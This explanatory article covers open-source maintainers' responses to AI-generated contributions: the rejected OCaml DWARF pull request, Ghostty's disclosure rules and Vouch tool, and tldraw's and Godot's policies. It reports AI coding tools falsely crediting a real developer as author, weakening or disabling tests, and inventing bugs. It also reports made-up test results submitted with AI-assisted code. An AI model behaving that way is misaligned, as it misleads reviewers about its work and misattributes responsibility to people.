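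The *Native debugging (gdb, lldb)* chapter of OCaml's official manual describes DWARF support on Linux, macOS and FreeBSD. The support available in 2025 was evidently not enough for Joel Reymont, a developer who complained that he couldn't debug OCaml on his Mac because it lacked DWARF information. His change added line numbers, symbols and variable names, and included a plug-in that made LLDB print OCaml's lists, tuples and strings in readable form. Records and variants, two common kinds of data, still appeared as tuples.

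### How Reymont made it

Reymont described the work on OCaml's forum in *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote most of the change. Codex, a similar tool from OpenAI, reviewed it, and Claude Code then dealt with the problems Codex found. When Claude Code kept getting stuck near the end, Codex wrote about the last tenth. Reymont directed the two tools for several days, refused to let them take shortcuts, and wrote no code himself. He said he would not have known how to build this before, but could follow and explain the result.

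He had already used AI to add command history and tab completion to OCaml's bytecode debugger. In the forum thread about that work, *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, he said he would work on DWARF support next and called it "a scientific experiment of sorts" to find out how far he could push AI.

One person in that thread warned Reymont that the change would affect many layers of the compiler, and suggested showing the work to people who knew the field before spending more time on it. Another, who was helping to build the same feature in OxCaml, a version of OCaml from the trading firm Jane Street, said the team hoped to bring its work into OCaml the following year. That developer invited Reymont to help with it instead of starting afresh, and offered to talk on a call.

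### Scherer's reasons

Gabriel Scherer, one of OCaml's maintainers, closed the pull request and explained why at some length. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* found that maintainers usually close or label slop pull requests without giving a reason, and that the reasons they do give include "looks AI to me". As 21CTO summarises them, Scherer's objections would mostly apply to a change of that size from anyone.

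Nobody had agreed on a design. Reymont had told the maintainers that the pull request was coming and sensed that they were against it, but he was announcing the change rather than asking how to make it. When he opened a separate thread called *What is the state of DWARF support on macOS?*, he already had a large pull request "almost ready to go". Some projects, such as Ghostty, now require maintainers to accept an issue before anyone submits code for it.

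OCaml was also short of reviewers, and had been for years before AI tools arrived. Scherer worried that large changes made with little effort could overwhelm the people who check everything else. No maintainer was willing to take on the 13,000-line change.

The code would also need upkeep, since any change to how the compiler handles variables might require a matching change to the debugging information. In a pull request reply that Reymont copied to the forum, a commenter wrote that the difficulty had long been finding a way to do this at "a reasonable maintenance burden". AI had made the code easy to write, but writing it had not been the main obstacle. Reymont asked people to bring any problems to him, but in the same forum thread he announced that he was moving on to a Lisp compiler of his own and then a graph database.

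The overlap with OxCaml made the change less valuable. If OCaml merged Reymont's version, the maintainers would later have to replace it or reconcile it with Jane Street's. An OxCaml developer told Reymont that "the source diff will be large" for their version too, and that moving it into OCaml would take time. The maintainers can therefore expect to review a huge change either way, but with OxCaml's version, people who have worked on the feature for years will be there to explain it.

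### Copied code and wrong credit

Scherer's remaining objection was about copyright. Several files in the pull request named Mark Shinwell of Jane Street as their author. Shinwell works on OxCaml and had nothing to do with the submission. When someone asked Reymont why the files named Shinwell, he replied, "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it."

That answer left two problems, which people often treated as one. The first was whether the AI tools had copied code from OxCaml. The second was that the files credited someone who had neither submitted them nor agreed to be credited.

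There was some evidence of copying. Tim McGilchrist, an OCaml contributor, noted that many of the files looked like OxCaml's. A developer on the forum said the change lacked the same features as OxCaml's version, such as debugging information for objects, and printed values with Python scripts when it could have used a plug-in built into the debugger. Two teams working separately might make one such choice in common, but several shared gaps are harder to explain that way. However, a tool that had learned from OxCaml's design could reproduce the gaps without copying the text.

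Reymont answered with an analysis by an AI, which concluded that no code had come from OxCaml and that there were substantial differences. This is weak evidence, because a language model has no dependable record of which texts shaped its output. It can compare two sets of files, as an ordinary program can, but there can be "substantial differences" even if some files are close copies. 21CTO and the news site DevClass both wrongly reported that Shinwell had requested the analysis. A reader on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News discussions, pointed out that Reymont had requested it and that Shinwell had not taken part.

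Shinwell's name doesn't prove copying either. A model that has learned from many compiler files with Shinwell's name at the top could put the same heading on new text. But the credit was a problem whichever explanation is right:

| | If the code came from OxCaml | If the code was new |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shinwell's name | may be correct, but nobody had checked | false, and it makes him answerable for work he never saw |
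| What OCaml would need | proof that the change follows OxCaml's licence | a corrected heading, and some other account of where the code came from |

OxCaml is open source, so borrowing from it is not necessarily wrong. But OCaml's maintainers could not tell whether any borrowing here was acceptable, and the one person who might have told them did not know. In a sentence from DevClass's report that the reader on frontpage quoted, Scherer called the tool's attribution of copyright to a real person "a clear sign that something is an issue". The evidence supports that claim, which is narrower than an accusation of theft.

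The credit could have been easy to get right. A month later, Willison wrote about another AI-made port and decided to credit the original's author in his own project too. He chose the name himself and could explain why he had included it.

### Whether AI-generated code costs more to review

A small team would struggle to review 13,000 lines from anyone, but the maintainers also claimed that AI-generated code is harder to review line for line. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) quotes the phrase "more taxing" from the case.

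*Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) argues that before AI, a working change was some proof of understanding, because a person who didn't understand a program could hardly get a change to it working. An AI-generated change can pass every automated test without anyone having understood it. Reviewers then have to judge whether they understand it themselves, and people are bad at that. Psychologists have found that people believe they can explain how a sewing machine or a photocopier works until someone asks them to.

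The code also looks right even when it is wrong, because a language model produces whatever text is most likely to come next. By contrast, a rested reviewer can often spot a tired programmer's mistake. Spinellis adds that people tend to trust automated systems and check their output less carefully.

All this is plausible, but the experiments behind it studied household devices and automation in general, and none timed people reviewing code. OpenAI has more direct evidence, though it comes from an AI code reviewer. As OpenAI gave the reviewer less time to think, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people. The test included only problems that people had already found, so the result may not apply to problems that everybody missed.

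Review feedback is also less useful when the code is AI-generated. A newcomer may never repeat a mistake once a maintainer has explained it, but *What Is Code Review For?* argues that a language model cannot learn from its mistakes in that way. If the contributor responds to criticism by regenerating the code, the reviewer has to read all of it again.

The evidence that AI increases the total amount of reviewing is much stronger. Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that anyone who had taken the trouble to learn the project deserved a careful review. He stopped feeling this way when most new pull requests seemed to come from short prompts, and he found the experience demotivating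 enough to question the future of open source.

LLVM, a large compiler project, gives much the same reason for its policy on AI tools. Its maintainers used to review almost anything, because posting a change suggested that the person might become a regular contributor. AI "shifts effort from the implementor to the reviewer", and reviewers can no longer infer much about a person from a posted change. A reviewer of Linux's memory management code gave up the job because of AI slop and a shortage of helpers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

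Not every maintainer finds AI-generated code so bad. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimated that AI played some part in about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library. By November 2026 the AI-made fixes were usually in the right area, whereas a year or so earlier they had mostly patched symptoms or been wrong. He was glad that users who once only complained could now send a patch, but he was still enraged by people who pasted his review comments into a chatbot and posted whatever came back. However, a fix to a library that one person knows thoroughly is much easier to judge than a new layer in a compiler.

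### The review in hours

*What Is Code Review For?* puts the most that a person can review at once at 400 lines. For 13,000 lines, that makes

13,000 ÷ 400 = 32.5

or 33 sittings. The source gives no time for a sitting. If one takes an hour, a single reviewer needs 33 hours to read the change once, and at an hour and a half each the total is about 50. A volunteer who can spare two sittings a week would finish in about four months. If the maintainers wanted a second opinion on everything, as they might for a compiler, the hours would double.

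These figures are rough. Tests and comments are quicker to read than the code that tracks variables through registers, 400 lines of which might take far more than an hour. The figures also leave out the time to discuss the change, request corrections and read them.

Reymont put in far more effort than the people who sent curl fake reports. Four full days of directing AI tools would come to 32 hours, about as long as the first reading. OCaml's problem was more a shortage of qualified reviewers than an imbalance in hours. Anyone with an AI subscription and a free week could have done what Reymont did, but only a handful of people know the compiler well enough to check it.

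Splitting the change into 33 pieces would have let the maintainers stop after the first piece, or ask for a different design before the other 32 were written, though reading all 33 would have taken no less time.

### Reymont's defence

Reymont needed a working OCaml debugger for the Mac and had tried other ways to get one before using AI tools. He was pleased when Jane Street released OxCaml with native debugging for the Mac, but he ran into trouble with its packages. He also thought of offering his help to Tarides, a company that maintains parts of OCaml's software, and hoped it might hire him to fix the problem. He finally got a working debugger after a few days with AI tools. By his account, all the tests passed, the comments and documentation were in order, and the code was clean.

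Reymont's most interesting argument was that a working implementation could now come before the discussion. Maintainers want thorough discussion and general agreement before anyone submits code. He thought that made sense when an implementation took months that nobody wanted to waste. But he could start a project by telling an AI to add DWARF information to OCaml, follow the project's conventions and test everything well, and the AI would ask questions as they arose. Weeks of discussion first would take longer than the programming, and without a working version people would be discussing guesses. Even the OxCaml developer who thought the code was largely a copy said it was cool to see a trial version running on ordinary OCaml.

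In another reply that Reymont copied to the forum, someone on OCaml's side described "different-to-the-point-of-being-incompatible" ways of developing software, neither of them fundamentally wrong, and said the project was partly to blame for having no clear policy on AI.

But Reymont's argument works better for a prototype than for a pull request. He could have published the code as a separate branch, used it on his own Mac and asked the maintainers what they thought of the approach. They could have spent half an hour looking at it. Asking them to merge it meant asking them to spend the 33 hours. With AI tools, writing code can take less time than discussing it, but for maintainers, discussing a change still takes much less time than reviewing it.

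The passing tests are also only limited evidence that the change was correct. A commit message of 13 November describes an early set that compiled programs with debugging turned on and checked that they ran correctly. A program can run correctly even when its debugging information is wrong, and a programmer would notice only when the debugger showed a false value. Reymont may have added better tests later, but AI tools wrote both the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding in one could easily recur in the other, and someone who knew the compiler would still have had to read them.

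Many readers on Hacker News were harsher, and one wanted to ban Reymont from computers. The same reader praised Scherer and another maintainer, David Allsopp, for their patience. In the thread where he announced the work, Reymont had called the change massive but promised that it would be "fun to review and poke holes in". The code was no worse for being an experiment, and his need for a debugger was still real, but the maintainers would have had to spend their time reviewing it. By the time OCaml's maintainers objected, he had noticed that several projects reacted the same way, and said he would stop bothering people with his "forced contributions" and build his own software instead.

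### OCaml's practice in 2026

OCaml did not ban AI afterwards, though some other projects have. Its contribution rules now include a file on AI, which a maintainer quoted in the forum thread *Rejecting AI-generated code*. The project refuses "low-effort productions of code that contributors do not understand", along with plagiarised work, hallucinated security reports, and experiments on people who have not agreed to them. It judges other contributions on their quality and expects contributors to be open about their tools. According to another participant, Allsopp occasionally uses language models for less central parts such as tests.

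The maintainer who quoted the rules doesn't program with AI and was unsure whether others should. He objected mainly to enforcing a ban. OpenJDK, the project behind the main open-source version of Java, tells its reviewers to be suspicious of anything "uncannily cheerful or meticulous". He did not want to train himself to read colleagues' work that way. Some of the brightest and most respectful students he teaches ignored his ban on AI tools because it made no more sense to them than a ban on automatic indentation, and he expected some programmers to react the same way.

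Another participant replied that a ban needs no policing, because most people respect a clear request and projects have always forbidden plagiarism without investigating every contribution. This participant also saw a weakness in judging code by merit. They argued that a project that promises to consider AI-generated code fairly commits its reviewers to reading it, and that those reviewers may become less patient with beginners who wrote their own code.

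OCaml's rule reduces that burden only when the lack of effort or understanding is obvious. It might not have settled Reymont's case, because he had spent days on the change and said he understood it. The maintainers would probably have argued with him about what "understand" means and then refused the change for its size and the missing design discussion, as Scherer did.

Opinion in the wider OCaml community remains divided. A newcomer who had built a web library entirely with AI wrote that the thread had put them off announcing it. Others encouraged them to announce it. One of them recalled only one strong rejection of AI, when somebody pushed unsolicited slop at "an already stretched compiler team".

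Several people wanted labels so they could avoid AI-generated packages for ethical or legal reasons, regardless of quality. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* would let authors record how they had used AI, and would let OCaml's package manager prioritize human-reviewed code. In the forum discussion, one participant wanted a view of the package collection without any AI-generated code, but recognized that authors would first have to label everything already in it. The same person asked how to label generated code that somebody had retyped by hand.

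## Ghostty's rules for AI-assisted contributions

Ghostty has required contributors to disclose AI use since 2025, whereas OCaml's developers discussed disclosure as something authors might volunteer. Ghostty is a terminal emulator, a program that provides a window for typing commands to a computer. Mitchell Hashimoto, best known for the software company HashiCorp, founded Ghostty and maintains it in his free time. In early 2026 he tightened its rules twice more, first by restricting AI-assisted pull requests and then by refusing pull requests from anyone a maintainer had not approved.

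Hashimoto uses AI every day. Most mornings he has an AI agent take a first look at new issues, and it makes progress on 10 to 20% of them, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. When he plans a feature, he often runs several agents side by side and combines the best parts of their work by hand. If an agent writes something he doesn't understand, he stops and tries to recreate it himself.

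### Compulsory disclosure in 2025

The 2025 rule required everyone who opened a pull request to disclose any use of AI tools. Hashimoto told SpecStory that he used to get one bad pull request every six months and that it now felt like one every other week. That would be an increase from two a year to 26, still far fewer than the hundreds of open pull requests at Apache DataFusion. Hashimoto talked more about losing patience than about losing time. He felt bad that one contributor had left after harsh feedback on a poor pull request, because he thought he would have been more patient ten years earlier.

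He wanted disclosure so he could decide how much attention to give each pull request. He tries to coach inexperienced contributors until their work is good enough to merge, but he saw no need to make that effort for an AI.

*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of how open-source projects govern AI-assisted contributions, similarly describes disclosure as a way to adjust the review, not as a moral signal. It adds that contributors may worry about being treated differently. Ghostty's contributors had reason to worry, because Hashimoto had openly said he would put less effort into coaching those who used AI. A beginner who wanted his help therefore had a motive not to disclose it.

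Even so, within weeks about half of Ghostty's pull requests included a disclosure. The true share of AI-assisted work was presumably higher. Many people will evidently disclose AI use when doing so doesn't get their work rejected. But they may not be the people who cause the trouble, since few of those who sent slop in the study by Raskin and colleagues had disclosed using AI.

### The policy of 22 January 2026

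Eight days after Stenberg proposed ending curl's bounty, Hashimoto (mitchellh) posted *Updated AI usage policy for contributions* and merged it the same day. He wrote that AI agents had removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on careless contributions. In engineering, backpressure is resistance that slows a flow. Changing a terminal program used to require finding the right code, understanding it and getting the change to work, and few people did all that for a change they didn't care about. Hashimoto thought the number of bad contributions had risen tenfold or more. That fits what he had told SpecStory, though both figures are impressions.

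Contributors now had to name the AI tool they used and state how much of the work it did. When someone suggested asking for the model instead, since some tools can run several, Hashimoto replied that he mainly needed to know that AI was involved. He planned to eventually ask for full transcripts of people's AI sessions, matched to the lines they changed, but too few tools supported this yet.

AI-assisted pull requests could only address issues that the maintainers had accepted. Maintainers would immediately close drive-by ones, which strangers sent without any request or prior discussion. According to Ghostty's contributing guide, bug reports and ideas start as discussions and become issues only once there is something definite to do. At OCaml, a rule like this would have stopped Reymont's 13,000 lines before anyone had to read them. The rule does not stop people from sending slop for accepted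 issues. Craig McLuckie, co-founder of Stacklok, described labelling issues as good for beginners and getting a flood of poor AI-generated submissions within a day, as InfoQ reported.

Ghostty also required contributors to check AI-made changes by using the program themselves. In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, one commenter thought this should be obvious for any code. Another replied that good automated tests are enough for some changes, but that AI tools often weaken or disable the tests instead of fixing the code.

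Contributors could use AI to help write issues and discussion posts if they reviewed and edited the text themselves, because AI tends to be wordy. One reader doubted this would work, because people who can't tell when AI writing is bad would sincerely believe they had reviewed it. Hashimoto banned AI-generated images, audio and video. Some readers found this inconsistent, because AI companies had trained their models on other people's code as well as their art. One programmer replied that he had written plenty of code and so felt entitled to decide about its use, but not about the use of artists' work.

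Ghostty's policy was to immediately ban anyone who submitted bad AI-generated work. It also threatened them with public ridicule, in words close to those curl used for people who sent it slop. Hashimoto apologised for the rules, blamed them on people who had used AI badly, and offered to help beginners who worked without AI.

The rules did not apply to Ghostty's maintainers. InfoQ wrote that Hashimoto had banned AI-generated code from Ghostty, but the rules did not ban it even for outside contributors. He had called his position "anti-idiot" rather than anti-AI, and pointed out that Ghostty is written with plenty of AI assistance.

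### Whether anyone can enforce disclosure

In the same thread on frontpage, antirez, the creator of the database Redis, called the policy "strictly unenforceable" because good work done with AI looks like good work done by hand. He wanted maintainers to judge the code and ignore how it was made. A commenter called ottah thought every rule was reasonable except disclosure. Ottah would take responsibility for the code but thought the tools were nobody else's business, just as projects don't ask which operating system an engineer uses.

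Another reader replied that judging only the code doesn't work when a bad change takes much less effort to produce than to check. Reviewers need some sign of whether a submission is worth their time before they start reading.

antirez is right that nobody can catch a skilful contributor who stays silent, but such a person does Ghostty little harm. Bad submissions often give themselves away, for example by being far too long. Disclosure would be most useful for code that looks careful but contains a subtle mistake, and there maintainers have to rely on people's honesty.

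Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI use spreads, because a label on nearly every pull request doesn't help reviewers sort them. One commenter expected disclosure to become boilerplate.

One supporter of sharing AI transcripts wanted to read the prompts before the code, to learn which parts to distrust. Simon Willison, who posts as simonw, keeps transcripts of his own work because they record why he had an agent solve a problem in a particular way. A critic replied that contributors would have to either clean up the messy record of their thinking or show it to strangers as it was. Another dreaded reading huge prompt files on top of huge changes.

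Hashimoto told SpecStory that he wanted to see a contributor's thinking and considered the AI's side of the conversation "noise". A full transcript contains a lot of that noise, so someone would have to edit or annotate it before it saved him any time. SpecStory was developing a product that records AI conversations alongside code, and its article presents that product as a way to give him what he wanted.

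### Whether lost effort explains the bad contributions

Several Hacker News commenters thought Hashimoto's argument about effort left out motive. They said people wanted to fill their GitHub profiles and had been submitting worthless changes for that reason long before AI. One suggested reading the policy with every mention of AI removed and found that it still made sense.

Hashimoto acknowledged that open source has always had poor contributions. It's fair to add that people's motives for sending careless work haven't changed much, but the work used to take long enough to limit how much of it they sent.

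AI-assisted contributions have caused more trouble for some projects than others. A developer of the chat program Zulip described months of AI slop, including pull requests with AI-generated "screenshots" of changes to the app. Zulip warns people who misuse AI and occasionally bans repeat offenders. But jdxcode, who maintains many open-source projects, reported getting ten times as many pull requests as before, generally of good quality. He wondered whether this was because he makes command-line tools, which may be easier for AI to work with.

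### Beginners, ridicule and the exemption for maintainers

Hashimoto's offer to beginners required them to give up AI. *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026), a post on the blog of Continue, which makes AI coding tools, cited Ghostty's policy as a sign that open source was becoming harder to enter after twenty years of becoming easier. Continue has a commercial interest in people contributing with AI, but some commenters on frontpage also worried about beginners. One recalled students so confident in their code that they blamed the programming language for their mistakes. Such people may be enthusiastic and inexperienced rather than lazy, and a zero-tolerance rule bars them from contributing again after one bad submission.

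A commenter called weinzierl objected that the policy made no allowance for a person's age or experience, or for how serious the offence was. Weinzierl accepted exclusion as a punishment but compared public ridicule to a medieval pillory, except that the record stays online permanently. Others replied that a project can't be patient with an endless stream of offenders, and that the maintainers had said they loved helping junior developers. One of these commenters preferred to wait and see how the maintainers used the rule.

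Readers also disagreed about whether ridicule works. Weinzierl thought it could not deter people who have no shame. Another reader defended its use at both Ghostty and curl, arguing that people who want a contribution on their CV would not want an employer to find a page calling them incompetent. This argument is more convincing for Ghostty, because someone collecting contributions for a CV has to be identifiable, while Stenberg's best-known target at curl used an alias.

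One reader asked sarcastically whether maintainers were exempt because they were too smart to produce slop. Hashimoto's explanation in the policy was that they had proved they could be trusted to use good judgment. Maintainers also have to deal with any problems in the code they merge, while an outside contributor can leave. The exemption is harder to justify for disclosure, because a maintainer's colleagues also have to review AI-assisted changes, and telling them about the AI would take almost no effort.

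### How a newcomer gets approved

A written policy can also fail because, as one commenter put it, the people who most need to read it don't read anything. On 7 February, Hashimoto announced Vouch, a tool that closes pull requests from people a project has not approved, whether or not they have read its policy (Willison, 2026). He wrote that people had told him to do something instead of just complaining, and he credited the idea to a system already used by a project called Pi.

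Suppose a newcomer wants to fix a bug in the way Ghostty draws text. By May 2026 the steps in Ghostty's contributing guide were these:

1. The newcomer opens a discussion in a category called "Vouch Request" and explains briefly, without AI-written text, what they want to change and why.
2. A maintainer who approves replies with the comment "!vouch". The software checks that this person has the authority to approve people, then adds the newcomer's username to a text file in the project.
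3. The newcomer opens a pull request. The software looks up the username, finds it in the file and leaves the pull request open.
4. Maintainers review the change as usual and decide whether to merge it.

If the newcomer skips the first step, the software closes the pull request automatically, however good the code is.

Approval is meant to be easy to get. Vouch's FAQ, quoted in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026), compares it to introducing yourself in any normal social setting. In response to the concern that someone could talk their way in, the FAQ explains that approval lets a person submit a change, but a reviewer still has to accept it.

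An AI can write an introduction too, but a maintainer can read one much faster than a pull request. To use invented but plausible numbers, if a request takes two minutes to read and a bad pull request takes half an hour to dismiss, the system saves time as long as it prevents at least one bad pull request for every fifteen requests. This calculation leaves out newcomers who would have sent something useful but gave up when they saw an extra step.

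Ghostty did not automatically approve people who had contributed before Vouch, so even those with years of accepted work had to introduce themselves and apply, as new contributors did. GitHub can now automatically exempt such people from its own caps on pull requests.

Vouch also changed the AI policy. The table compares the January rules with the later version of Ghostty's *AI Usage Policy* and the contributing guide.

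| Subject | January 2026 | After Vouch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | tool and extent of use | the same |
| Who may open a pull request | anyone, but with AI only for accepted issues | only approved people, with or without AI |
| Checking the code | a person must test it in use | the contributor must be able to explain it without AI |
| AI-written text | allowed after human editing | the same, except in requests for approval |
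| Penalty for slop | ban and public ridicule | entry on a public list, which blocks future contributions |
| Maintainers | exempt | exempt |

According to the guide, anyone's pull request may still be closed or left waiting if it has no accepted issue. Hashimoto had therefore replaced a strict rule about AI with a strict one about unfamiliar contributors, which is easier to enforce because software can look up a name. The new rule is also a barrier to newcomers who never use AI, though AI users were the reason for it.

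### The public list of denounced users

Maintainers can also denounce someone, which puts a minus sign in front of that person's username in the same file. They can add a reason, and *Vouch*, mitchellh's page for the tool, gives the example "Submitted AI slop". Bots then close everything the person submits to Ghostty.

Ghostty's contributing guide reserves denouncement for people who repeatedly break the rules or repeatedly submit poor work, while its AI policy applies it to anyone whose bad contribution is clearly AI slop. The guide's passage on denouncement doesn't mention an appeal.

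Someone banned from Ghostty gains nothing by opening a new account, as people did at curl, because the new account has no approval either. So Vouch would keep most bad contributors out even without a list of offenders. The list mainly serves to warn other projects. In its guide, Ghostty invites projects that trust its maintainers' judgment to block the same people automatically, and Hashimoto hoped that approvals and denouncements would eventually have "ripple effects" from one project to the next.

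Letting other projects import the list is the riskiest part of the design. A maintainer who knows the case can weigh a beginner's mistake against everything else the person has done, but maintainers who import the list see only a username and perhaps a few words. If Ghostty's maintainers wrongly list someone, that person may be blocked from projects they have never visited.

In *Vouch*, a Hacker News thread started by chwtutha, one commenter compared sharing approvals between projects to PGP, an encryption system whose users were supposed to confirm one another's identities. The commenter considered that network a failure and expected shared approvals to have the same problems. The most careless project in a group would set the standard for all of them, few people would want to check newcomers, and hardly anyone would update old decisions. The commenter had no objection to a single project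 keeping its own list.

Within weeks, the developer rosslazer presented in *Show HN* an index that collects the public Vouch files from across GitHub and ranks people by score, with approvals from popular projects counting for more. The developer planned to let projects approve high scorers automatically. A reader objected that anyone could create a batch of projects and approve themselves, and that the scores would draw contributors away from small projects. The developer liked the reader's suggestion of a better formula but said Vouch was not yet used enough to need one.

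Hashimoto generally answers such concerns by saying that each project decides for itself whom to approve, whose lists to trust and what happens when someone is denounced. He wrote that he was "not the value police for the world". This protects projects from having to adopt his judgments, but it gives less protection to a denounced person, who has no say in which projects read Ghostty's list.

At first, Rudra reported, only people with permission to change a project's code could approve others, and those they approved could not. By mid-February, Hashimoto had let projects name additional approvers on a separate list, and helpers who sort issues could also approve newcomers. That spreads the work, but it also means that projects sharing their lists rely on more people's judgment.

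### Who copied Ghostty, and what is known about the results

Other projects soon borrowed the policy's text. The *AI POLICY* of the strategy game Beyond All Reason credits Ghostty and repeats its argument that the problem is how people use AI. Another project's *AI Usage Policy* follows Ghostty's almost sentence by sentence but is gentler. It says people who send slop "may be blocked", and it omits the threat of a public list and the exemption for maintainers. The *AI POLICY* of the search engine SearXNG keeps the sentence about denouncing bad AI drivers but is stricter about AI use. A person must have contributed more to the code than the AI did, and can use AI in issues and descriptions only for translation.

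There are fewer signs that the vouching tool spread. More than 3,000 people had starred it on GitHub by 16 February, eleven days after Hashimoto created it, but a star only marks interest. In *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs* (stevepiercy), a developer tired of poor submissions suggested the tool to the community of Plone, a system for managing websites. The person who replied praised Ghostty's AI policy and asked whether anyone planned to try the tool.

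Rudra's article cited curl when recommending Vouch, but Vouch would not have suited curl's security reports. A project that ignores reports from strangers may miss a dangerous flaw, whereas closing a stranger's pull request usually means losing only some code.

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, most of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Ghostty's general approach was common. Of the policies, 83% allow or encourage AI in code, 67% demand a high level of human involvement, and 49% require disclosure. RustPython's disclosure rule matches Ghostty's nearly word for word, though it also calls for the information to appear in the messages attached to each change.

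Projects disagree about what contributors should disclose. The Linux kernel project dropped its requirement to name the AI model because its developers did not want to advertise proprietary software for free. The Python project Requests tells contributors to remove any label crediting an AI as co-author and to take full ownership of every line. Ghostty asks for the name of the tool, although Hashimoto said he mainly wanted to know whether people had used AI at all.

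His harsher measures are less common. Of the 188 measures against slop that Hora and colleagues counted in the policies, 91 involved closing pull requests with little or no review and 39 involved banning users. Only nine restricted newcomers or other outsiders, and only three publicly denounced people.

It is still largely unknown how well any of these rules work. Of the 92 separate AI policy files that Hora and colleagues tracked, 84 date from 2026 and half have already changed, so their popularity doesn't show that they work. The researchers consider it unclear whether bans and limits on newcomers are good for a project in the long run. Ghostty would be a good place to study this, because Vouch records each approval and denouncement as a dated change to a public file. Someone could compare those dates with the pull requests that Ghostty merged from newcomers before and after February 2026.

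## How tldraw, Godot and Debian responded

Ghostty accepts code from outside contributors whom a maintainer has approved. In January 2026, tldraw, which makes the drawing tool of the same name, decided to refuse all outside code. The game engine Godot kept accepting outside code but announced a ban on most AI-written code in June. Debian, a Linux distribution, made no decision in March and voted in August to neither endorse nor prohibit AI.

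### The issues Ruiz had not checked

Steve Ruiz, tldraw's founder, explained the policy in *Stay away from my trash!* (2026). tldraw had received pull requests that looked good and passed its tests, and had even merged some. Then Ruiz noticed that the people submitting them ignored the project's template, and that some abandoned large changes because they never signed tldraw's contributor agreement. He looked them up and found that they had opened dozens of pull requests across dozens of other projects.

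Later pull requests were better made but proposed fixes for bugs that did not exist. Each cited an issue in tldraw's repository, and Ruiz discovered that his own AI script had written those issues.

Ruiz had built a command for Claude Code that turned a hurried note into a full issue. For example, he might type that he wanted something like the paint bucket in Google Docs, to copy one shape's style to another. Claude Code would study the project and post a detailed issue, followed by an analysis of the cause or a suggested implementation. This worked if the bug was obvious or the note was detailed. If the note was too vague, the AI might invent a bug or suggest a useless fix, and Ruiz would rewrite the issue or close it. But before he could, some contributors gave the issue to their own AI tools, which wrote code to match it without questioning it.

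Ruiz's notes were also poor before he used AI, but an issue containing little more than "fix bug in sidebar" did no harm because nobody outside tldraw would put serious work into it. The AI-written issues looked like careful bug reports. Ruiz would have checked whether one made sense before acting on it, but outside contributors didn't know the project well enough to do that.

He therefore caused part of the problem himself, and could have reduced it by keeping unchecked notes in a private list. That would not have stopped the earlier pull requests, in which people had told an AI to fix a reported issue.

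### Whether tldraw needs outside code

Ruiz did not object to AI-written code, since he and his team also use AI to write code. But if writing code is the easy part, he asked, "why would I want someone else to write it?" He had tried to fix some of the strange pull requests with Claude, and kept thinking it would have been easier to generate the change himself.

Ruiz illustrated the point with one of his own first contributions, new arrowheads for a drawing tool called Excalidraw. The maintainers closed his pull request because he had not discussed the idea first. He stayed, learned the history of the problem, and found that the hard part was deciding how users should choose an arrowhead for each end of a line. After several rounds of design, he wrote a new version, which the maintainers accepted. He thought that with today's tools all that discussion would still be necessary, but writing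 the final code would be almost a formality. tldraw therefore still wants bug reports and ideas from outsiders.

This argument is good for a company with its own developers but weaker for a volunteer project, which also needs people who will one day review other people's code. The code in Ruiz's closed pull request was no use to Excalidraw, but the pull request started a conversation that turned him into a useful contributor.

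tldraw first called the policy temporary, until GitHub provided better tools for managing contributions, as RedMonk noted. GitHub has since let projects restrict and cap pull requests, but in November 2026 tldraw's *Contributing* still ruled out external contributions. Outsiders can link to code in their own copy of the project if an example would help explain an issue. GitHub's tools may not be good enough for Ruiz, but his post suggests he would now refuse outside code anyway.

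A few other projects have also closed to outside contributions. CodeNote's *From Policy Documents to Closing the Gate* reported that Ladybird, a browser engine, stopped taking public pull requests on 5 June.

### Godot's reviewers

Godot had roughly 4,681 open pull requests in February 2026, according to Particle News. That month the game developer Adriaan de Jongh complained on Bluesky that AI-generated pull requests were wasting Godot reviewers' time. GamingOnLinux (2026) quoted him as saying that the changes often made no sense and that the people submitting them did not understand them. Rémi Verschelde, one of Godot's main maintainers, replied that AI slop was becoming "increasingly draining and demoralizing".

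Verschelde wrote that reviewers had to second-guess a newcomer's pull request several times a day. Spilled's *Godot Engine maintainers say AI-code submissions crush their ability to keep up* quoted the questions they asked themselves. If the description was long-winded AI text, they wondered whether a person had written at least some of the code. They also wondered whether the author understood the code, and whether the author had tested it or made up the test results.

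Most of these questions are about the author, so a reviewer can't answer them just by reading the code. Invented test results are especially time-consuming, because the reviewer has to run the tests again. Newcomers who did everything properly also come under suspicion.

PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions* reports that Verschelde asked for donations to pay more maintainers, the only workable remedy he could think of. He was reluctant to rely on software that claims to detect AI-written text. More paid reviewers would shorten the queue but would not make reviewing slop any more rewarding.

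In June Verschelde published figures on the AI-assisted code that Godot had accepted. Santra (2026) reported that the project had merged about 3,700 pull requests over two release cycles, of which 47 (1.27%) disclosed AI use. Some of the 47 were Verschelde's own experiments. The count leaves out undisclosed AI use and everything Godot rejected, so it doesn't show how much AI-written code people were sending. But it suggests that under a ban on AI-assisted code, Godot would lose few contributions from people who disclose AI use.

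### Godot's new rules

The Godot Foundation (2026), which supports the engine's development, announced stricter rules on 30 June after months of discussion. Contributors may use AI only for minor help, such as completing a line of code or finding and replacing text, and must disclose that use. The rules forbid "vibe coding", or having an AI build software with little or no manual coding. Godot was already banning people for this and for submitting the work of autonomous AI agents. Contributors must also write their own messages to maintainers, though they may use machine translation.

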